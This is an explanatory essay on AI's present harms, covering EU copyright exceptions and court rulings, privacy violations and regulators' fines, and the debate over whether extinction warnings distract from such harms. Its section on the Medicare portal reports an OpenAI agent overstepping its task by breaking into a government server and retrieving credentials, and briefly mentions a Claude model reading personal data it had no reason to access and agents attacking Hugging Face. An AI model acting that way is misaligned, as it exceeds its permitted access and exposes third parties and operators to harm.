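The European Union has a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of text or data to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. For online material, owners can do this in machine-readable form. Article 3 gives research organisations and institutions such as libraries a separate exception for scientific research, from which owners cannot opt out.

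These rules give developers more certainty than fair use, but they put the burden of opting out on authors. An opt-out also does little for an author whose book a company has already used. Lawmakers wrote the directive before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers still dispute how much of generative AI counts as data mining.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that both these copies and the outputs infringed copyright. In its view, the data-mining exception covers the copying needed for analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. The first-instance judgment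 was open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had mostly ruled against Getty Images, a photo agency, in its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point, because early versions of the model had sometimes generated its watermark. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

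The Munich and London judgments rest on different facts, although they appear to contradict each other. The German judges saw a model reproduce particular lyrics, while the English judge had no comparable evidence of stored photographs. A model can memorise a song that appears on thousands of websites and retain almost nothing recognisable of a photograph that appeared only once in its training data. The London judgment doesn't establish that training on Getty's photographs would have been legal in Britain.

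### A hard case: lawful copies and lost sales

Suppose a company buys one copy of every romance novel in print, scans them and trains a model on them. The model never reproduces a passage, but people use it to publish thousands of new romances. A novelist who earns $2 a copy used to sell 10,000 copies a year and now sells 8,000, so she loses $4,000 a year.

Under Alsup's reasoning she has no claim, because the company bought her book, the training was transformative and copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Chhabria's reasoning gives her a chance if she can show that the model caused the fall in sales. The Ross decision might help her argue that she lost a licence fee, but her case involves generative AI, which the Third Circuit set apart. In the European Union the result could depend on whether she had reserved her rights. Even if she hadn't, she could rely on the general rule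 in EU copyright law that exceptions must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation.

She would find it difficult to prove that the use of her novel caused her lost sales. If the company had left out only her novel, the model would have been almost exactly as good and she would have lost almost the same sales. Her loss comes from the use of the whole genre. If every romance novelist had been able to refuse, the model might have been much worse at writing romances. Alsup faced a similar problem with the pirated library, where Anthropic argued that one lost sale was too small to matter. He rejected this because judges have to consider what would happen if everyone could do the same. A court could extend that reasoning to training, although he did not.

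#### Theft or learning

Developers compare training with reading. A novelist reads hundreds of other novels, learns their techniques and owes their authors nothing beyond the price of the books. Alsup found it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they draw on a book they have read. Copyright leaves ideas and style free for later writers to use, so by this argument a model can learn the conventions of romance novels without taking anyone's property.

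Creators answer that the comparison leaves out the copying and the scale. A person can read a book without making a copy in the legal sense, whereas a developer makes many. Authors can tolerate a human reader learning from them because that reader might write a few rival novels in a lifetime, but a model can help produce thousands in a week. The developer also sells access to the model, and chose the novels because good writing improves the product. Some people in the industry have expressed similar views, including Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who in January 2023 called the practice "the largest theft of labor in human history", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*.

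"Learning" describes reasonably well what happens in the model, but that doesn't settle whether the developer may make the copies that learning requires. Calling the training "theft" presumes that the novelist had a right to stop it, which is the point in dispute. Her $4,000 loss is a present harm even if no court ever finds infringement, much like the lost income of a freelance translator. Conversely, someone who pirates a forgotten novel that nobody would have bought infringes copyright but causes almost no loss.

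### Which claims the evidence supports

| Conduct | Main rulings by December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a permanent library of pirated books | Infringing, in Bartz | Whether a training purpose excuses piracy, as Chhabria thought in Kadrey |
| Scanning purchased books | Fair use, in Bartz | Whether appeal courts agree |
| Training generative models on books | Fair use, in Bartz and Kadrey | Market dilution, lost licence fees and the OpenAI cases |
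| Training a direct competitor that generates nothing new | Not fair use, in Ross, on appeal | Damages |
| Storing works in a model | Infringing for memorised lyrics, in GEMA; no stored copy, in Getty | Appeals, and how much models memorise |
| Outputs close to the original | Infringing, in GEMA | The claims against OpenAI in New York |

Singh's side of the argument depends on at least some copyright harm being real. The pirated library is one such harm, with identifiable victims, a court ruling and a $1.5 billion payment. The Munich judgment adds a second example from a different stage, though a higher court could overturn it. The claim that AI training is itself infringement has much less support. Two American judges have rejected it on the evidence before them, and the appeal court that ruled against Ross deliberately did not decide the question for generative AI.

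Developers can therefore easily answer critics who complain about copyright in general by citing Alsup's ruling on training and ignoring the one on piracy. A complaint about particular conduct is harder to avoid and suggests a remedy. Courts can address piracy through damages and deletion, and HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files it still has. Those remedies would not help the romance novelist, whose book the company bought. If judges reject the market dilution argument, she would need legislators to create a new right to payment.

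## Privacy violations by AI systems

A privacy violation is a flow of personal information that breaks the norms under which someone gave it. This definition comes from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), in which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of that name. Whether a flow breaks the norms depends on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who passes it on, who receives it, and on what terms. If a patient tells her doctor that she is pregnant, the doctor can tell a midwife without breaking the norms. Telling the patient's employer would break them, even though only the recipient is different.

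Private information doesn't have to be secret. A patient may have told forty friends about her illness, but her doctor still isn't allowed to tell her employer. Privacy also differs from data security, which means keeping unauthorised people out of a system. A fertility app that sells its users' records to advertisers violates their privacy even if nobody has broken into its systems. Security can also be breached without violating anyone's privacy, as when a thief steals a company's sales figures.

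The definition is harder to apply where no norm exists yet. Someone who answered a question on a cooking forum in 2009 had no expectations about chatbots. Nissenbaum is suspicious of information flows that depart from established norms, but she accepts that they can be legitimate if they serve the purposes of the setting better than the old practice. On this view, developers owe forum users a justification for training on their posts, and people can reasonably disagree about whether developers have one.

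### Five kinds of violation

Developers collect a lot of personal data when they gather training material from the web. In 2022 a Californian artist known as Lapine found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images that developers have used to train image generators. Her doctor had taken the photographs in 2013, and she told Ars Technica that she had agreed to their use only in her medical file. She suspected they had left his practice after he died in 2018. Whoever put them online broke the norm first, but LAION's automated collection then passed them on to developers worldwide. Material that anyone can download may therefore still be private in Nissenbaum's sense.

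Models can also repeat personal data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages from its training data word for word. One passage gave a real person's name, e-mail address, phone number, fax number and street address. Of the 604 memorised passages the researchers confirmed, 78 (about 13%) consisted mainly of contact details or named individuals outside news reports. The researchers were looking for memorised text, so the 13% does not measure how often a chatbot reveals such details in ordinary use. The passages were already on the web, but a popular chatbot that gives out a phone number exposes it to far more people than a forgotten web page does.

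An AI system can infer and reveal private facts that nobody gave it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for each writer's location, age, sex, income and other attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The researchers checked the guesses against the conclusions of human readers, not the users' own answers, so the figure measures how closely GPT-4 matches a careful person. A careful person could already profile one user this way, but the researchers estimate that a model does it at about a hundredth of the cost, which makes it practical to profile people on a mass scale.

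Companies sometimes disclose what users tell their chatbots. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google's search engine had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user pressed the share button, Grok created a web page that search engines could find, without warning the user. A conversation meant for one friend could therefore become public. Some users had asked about medical and psychological problems.

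It is less clear whether a court-ordered disclosure violates privacy. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Few users could have expected this, but the order followed an established norm, because companies have long had to produce records in lawsuits and the court limited who could see the chats.

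Surveillance often uses information that people gave for another purpose. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched a blurry security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. The mistake made the harm much worse, but even a correct match would have involved searching every licensed driver's photograph for a suspect.

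### Sexual images of real people

AI can turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic sexual image of the person in it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted all sexualised images, so the estimate doesn't show how many depicted real people who had not consented. X restricted the feature in January 2026, and the European Commission opened an investigation that month.

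Contextual integrity explains part of what is wrong with these images. A woman who posts a holiday photograph for her friends has not agreed to let strangers use it for pornography. But the finished image reveals nothing true about her body, and the worst harm is that other people can use it to humiliate, threaten or blackmail her. That harm would be as bad if the user had drawn the image from memory. So these images are privacy violations because of how people make them, but the harm goes well beyond privacy.

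The EU has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in July 2026, added the ban to the EU's AI Act. Practices prohibited by the Act carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and is too new to have an enforcement record.

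Rules for AI systems also do little about an image that is already circulating, so victims depend on other laws. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing them by June 2027.

### What regulators have achieved

European regulators have announced large fines against AI companies but have had much less success enforcing them. Most of the total is from fines against Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the web and sells the police a tool for searching them. In 2024, the Dutch regulator said Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photographs.

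| Regulator | Company | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | OpenAI | €15 million (2024) | Annulled by a court in Rome in March 2026 |
| Italy | Clearview AI | €20 million (2022) | In force, but Clearview denies that EU law applies to it |
| Greece | Clearview AI | €20 million (2022) | As above |
| France | Clearview AI | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order (2023) | As above |
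| Netherlands | Clearview AI | €30.5 million (2024), plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations | Clearview did not file an objection, so the regulator says it can no longer appeal |
| United Kingdom | Clearview AI | About £7.5 million (2022) | Overturned in 2023; a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back |

The EU fines against Clearview, without the conditional Dutch penalty, come to:

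€20m + €20m + €20m + €5.2m + €30.5m = €95.7m

Clearview has no office in the EU, and the Austrian privacy organisation noyb says the company has ignored the fines. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case might be harder to ignore, because the managers could be arrested if they travel to Europe.

The British dispute was about jurisdiction. The first tribunal found that Clearview's clients monitored people in Britain and that Clearview's own processing was related to this monitoring, but it thought that work for foreign police forces lay outside British data-protection law. The higher tribunal rejected that view. Its decision didn't restore the fine, because the first tribunal still has to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal.

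OpenAI has much more to lose in Europe than Clearview does. At the end of March 2023 the Italian regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to training on their data. The later fine was partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called it disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period, and had it annulled. The temporary order therefore changed OpenAI's practices more than the fine did. Regulators can use such an order against any company that wants European customers, but not against a company like Clearview that only collects Europeans' photographs.

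### Whether a model contains personal data

Fines and orders leave unresolved what should happen to a model trained on personal data. EU law gives people rights to see, correct and, in some circumstances, erase personal data about them. Those rights might apply to the model itself if it contains such data, but otherwise they apply only to the training material and the model's output.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models contain no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and adjusts billions of numbers that record how the fragments relate to each other. No single number is about a particular person, and the authority's view is that any address the model outputs is newly generated. On this view, a developer could keep a model even if training it had broken the law.

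The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could deliberately or accidentally obtain personal data from it about the people in its training material. The Board's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts.

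The Board's test is the better one because it depends on whether someone can recover the information. The Hamburg argument would wrongly imply that a compressed photograph doesn't contain a picture of a person, since the file is also a list of numbers, none of which is about anybody. The Munich court reasoned similarly to the Board when it held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics.

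But the result of the test depends on whose data is in question. A model may reliably give a prime minister's date of birth but retain nothing about a woman who once appeared in a local newspaper. The result may also depend on who holds the model. In September 2025, in a case about comments with the names removed, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the people. If courts apply this to AI, the same model could contain personal data when its developer runs it but not when a small business does.

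ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, as having murdered two of his sons. The story included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. The privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. A developer can block such an answer or let the chatbot look up better information, but the false association may remain in the model. If the law treats the model as containing his data, these fixes may not be enough. Nobody has a cheap and reliable way to remove one person's data from a large model, and retraining it for each request would be far too expensive.

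### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was the month before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that before breaking into the portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

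OpenAI acknowledged that the agent read source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) gives a better reason to believe this than the company's word: officials said that the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

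OpenAI first told the government by e-mail that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but less than three weeks later its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The government's early reassurances also needed correcting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said OpenAI's contacts with three other Australian agencies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health department system, and that it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible.

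#### The delay

OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and tests. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company e-mailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The e-mail went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived.

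Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, "but it's not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He promised that OpenAI would in future notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also said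 OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

#### A privacy violation or a security breach?

The agent plainly acted outside its scope. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Marles compared the portal to information behind a low fence and said the agent had climbed over without anyone asking it to. People could still stop the agent, so this was overreach rather than a loss of control in the strict sense.

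Whether the incident was also a privacy violation depends on how broadly the term is defined. In a broad sense it was, because the agent broke the portal's terms of access and obtained health data that ultimately came from patients and that the government had chosen not to publish. But contextual integrity, the stricter definition, protects information about particular people, and nothing known so far shows that the agent received any. Aggregate figures can occasionally reveal something about an individual, for example if only one person in a small town takes a rare medicine. That seems unlikely here, because Marles said that the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. The known facts therefore establish a security breach but not a privacy violation in the strict sense.

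The Medicare breach alarmed people because of who did it rather than what it exposed. An ordinary hack can be far worse for privacy. In 2022, criminals stole personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, Australia's largest private health insurer.

In the Anthropic test, an early Claude Opus 4.6 read personal information that a user had given to another service, which the model had no legitimate reason to access. This meets both definitions, since it was overreach and also a present harm to an identifiable person. The Medicare agent might have done the same if the portal had held patients' records, because the agent kept looking for an answer after the system refused it access.

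The same safeguards would have helped in both cases. After the breach, OpenAI cut the live internet connection in the research environments involved and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. The company said its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the Medicare intrusion. These measures keep an agent within its scope and protect the people whose data it might otherwise reach.

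Australia plans to require AI companies to report both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including this requirement, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator would test models independently and could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and until then AI companies decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

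## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some people have already lost work, royalties or privacy because of AI. The distraction argument is that these people would get more help if the public, journalists and politicians heard less about extinction.

### How extinction became mainstream news

O'Connell (2026) writes in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that the people who warned of extinction a decade ago were a small but vocal group, and that AI was still an abstraction to almost everyone else. They reached a much larger audience after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger the whole world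 should work to reduce. The heads of the leading AI companies and many academics signed it.

Politicians soon took up the subject. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

The next wave began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Coxon's post on X had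 more than 150 million views, though X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen.

Within a week, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for AI development to slow down. Some of their staff had asked for this earlier. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow development.

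The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a junior researcher, started a panic over claims others had made for years. He suggests that it may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about AI. The summer's news probably added to the panic, since Coxon resigned less than two weeks after investigators reported how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.

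### What the critics claim

In June 2023 *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the scientific journal Nature, gave the argument its best-known form. It said that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

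*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is more concerned about a few companies gaining unprecedented economic and computing power while the public discusses science fiction.

Critics raised the objection again in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. On the same day, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, listed fraud, the generation of child pornography, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College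 London, who says claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for the real dangers, intentionally or not.

Stilgoe's qualification separates the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms from the claim that companies promote such talk because it makes their products look impressive or helps them shape regulation. Critics often conflate the two, but either can be true without the other. If a newspaper drops an article about wrongful arrests to make room for an interview with a researcher who sincerely fears extinction, she has crowded out a present harm without any commercial motive. A company that exaggerates the danger of its model to impress investors has acted badly, but if the article about wrongful arrests still appears, it hasn't distracted anyone from that harm.

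Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith and that the warnings are not purely cynical marketing. Lennard considers it a waste of time to speculate about what executives believe, because the talk is convenient for them either way. Ball and Lennard therefore don't need to prove bad faith to make their arguments, but they do need evidence about the warnings' effects.

### The argument step by step

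Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk affects investment, executives' influence, public debate and legislation in the ways critics claim. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

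Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success explains this growth better than talk of extinction does, because it both attracted investors and frightened people. They add that the investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are executives in other industries, because they have money and access. Tobacco and energy companies used that access to play down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues also find little sign that AI companies are steering the debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's head called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. In the same year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the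 company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted the public to worry about dangerous AI.

They point out that politicians kept working on present problems. For instance, President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

Their objections to the second premise are more general. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, and that someone who starts to worry about extinction may become more interested in AI's other risks. They cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations in the field were still receiving money. They conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported".

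That verdict is fair, but some of the objections are weaker than they seem. Even if ChatGPT is the main cause of the investment boom, talk of all-powerful machines may have added to it. A lack of evidence for a causal link isn't evidence against one, particularly when hardly anyone has looked. The examples come from 2023 and 2024, before the much larger wave of 2026. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether such campaigns do damage.

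Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction may distract somewhat from present harms. A developer worried about those harms might spend money on removing biased and toxic text from training data. If she worried mainly about extinction, she might consider that work useless and spend the money on something else.

"Distraction" is also too vague to test as a single claim. It can mean at least five things:

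- The public worries less about present harms.
- Journalists cover present harms less.
- Money and researchers move away from present harms.
- Legislators pass fewer laws against present harms.
- Companies get away with more, or do less to prevent harm.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. The evidence is good only for the first.

### Public concern

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The samples were balanced for political ideology and gender.

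One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's capability to cause each of them on a scale from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in the second experiment they asked about the two separately. Participants rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and its impact if it occurred, both on scales from 1 to 10. The third experiment used all three measures.

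The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
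|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
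| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, which shows that people had absorbed them. Six of the last seven rows are positive, although only one of those is significant. Most would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In all groups of the third experiment, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

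The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic could reasonably take it as a sign of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tried to replicate it in the third experiment and found a small rise instead. The rise had an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect in that sample probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4. A fall as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely, but a small fall remains plausible. The two results may also differ for reasons other than chance, because only the second experiment had British participants, and each of them rated one statement per category instead of all of them.

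These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the two subjects compete. A participant could give both risks a nine, whereas a voter who writes one letter to her representative has to choose a subject. The control group also read nothing, so the experiments don't measure what readers miss when an article about extinction replaces one about facial recognition, as may happen in a newspaper. Five headlines are also far less than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

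Hoes and Gilardi also did not study editors, funders or legislators. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the results count against an effect on individuals, but think that effects on the political agenda, funding and regulation are still possible.

### News coverage

Most claims about coverage rest on impressions. O'Connell wrote that the international media were working themselves into a state of anxiety in September 2026, and he quoted headlines about the end of humanity from The New York Times and the Financial Times. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines, by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, as evidence that alarmist articles about AI often discuss existential themes. But no one seems to have published a count showing how the coverage of September 2026 divided between extinction and present harms, or whether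 articles about present harms became rarer.

Such a count would have to measure both the number of articles about present harms and their share of AI coverage. For example, a newspaper might run 20 articles about AI in an ordinary week, 15 of them about present harms, and 40 in the week after Coxon's post, 18 of them about present harms. The drop in share from 75% to 45% could be mistaken for distraction, even though readers got three more articles about present harms than usual. To find out whether talk of extinction had crowded out coverage of present harms, a researcher would need the totals for several weeks before and after 8 September, and would have to allow for other events, such as a big court ruling.

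The critics' articles suggest that discussion of extinction sometimes draws attention to present harms. Lennard and Ball got space to write about data centres, fraud and copyright because extinction was in the news. O'Connell used his column on extinction to tell readers that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars from its settlement with authors. Editors might have run other articles about those harms anyway, so these examples don't rule out that talk of extinction displaces coverage of present harms, but they show that it doesn't always do so.

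Ball is more convincing when he criticises the quality of the coverage. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence. Ball also noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%. In his Prospect essay he cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that journalists treat people inside the industry as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". If she is right, people who study present harms could lose influence even if the number of articles about those harms stayed the same.

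### Research money and talent

Singh's original complaint was about resources. El Louadi also says that talk of extinction misallocates policy attention and funding, but he doesn't say how much money moved or where it came from.

Whether extinction research takes money from work on present harms depends heavily on who is paying. A donor who funds it because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, in which case research on AI and employment has lost nothing. But when a public agency has a fixed budget for AI research, each grant for one subject leaves less for the others. Competition for researchers also varies by field. A computer scientist could work on either privacy or the control of future systems, but few labour economists are likely to leave their field for alignment research.

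Some indirect evidence suggests that existential risk occupies only a small part of academic research. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, searched two large databases of scholarly publications in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 188 different items, of which only 81 were relevant articles. Of the 4,000 researchers who answered an open question about their worries, only 3% named existential risk. But neither figure covers research by AI companies or work that appears only online, where the extinction debate largely takes place.

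### Legislation and the political agenda

Critics reply to the experiments by arguing that institutions set agendas, rather than public opinion. In the fullest version of this argument, Bareis and colleagues say that politicians and the public have limited attention, so any resources spent on one imagined future must come from other futures or from present problems. Dramatic stories win this competition easily, especially when the people telling them run large companies or have Nobel prizes.

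Bareis and colleagues offer several examples of influence. Von der Leyen adopted the extinction warning within four months. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of extinction, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues also mention ties between the American government and investors such as Marc Andreessen, which is an odd example because Andreessen has publicly ridiculed fears that AI will kill people.

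These examples show that people worried about extinction have gained influence. Distraction also requires that other issues lost out as a result. The European case is evidence against that, because the resulting code of practice has a chapter on copyright as well as one on safety. Bareis and colleagues' review wasn't designed to detect such losses, since it examined what the 81 articles assume about AI rather than how parliaments spend their time. It found that almost none of the articles considers the chips, money and politics on which its forecasts depend, which is a serious criticism of the literature.

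California's legislators have worked on both kinds of risk, so the two can be compared more directly there. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies and partly because he thought a law about the largest models would overlook dangers from smaller, specialised ones. His office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including several against deepfakes. In 2025 he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone followed in 2026.

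| Place | Mainly about catastrophic risk | Mainly about present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024), SB 53 (2025) | Deepfake laws (2024), ban on firing by AI alone (2026) |
| United States | | Take It Down Act, on sexual images |
| European Union | AI Act's safety rules for the most capable models | AI Act's rules for uses such as recruitment, and its ban on sexual images of people who have not consented |

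On this short list, laws about present harms outnumber those about catastrophe. Legislators in all three places kept passing them after extinction became a public issue, so the strong claim that doomsday talk stops such laws is false. The list is incomplete, though, and the laws differ greatly in importance. A critic could also argue that Californian legislators might have spent the months they gave to SB 1047 on a strong privacy law instead. Counting existing laws can't test that argument, because the count leaves out bills that nobody had time to write.

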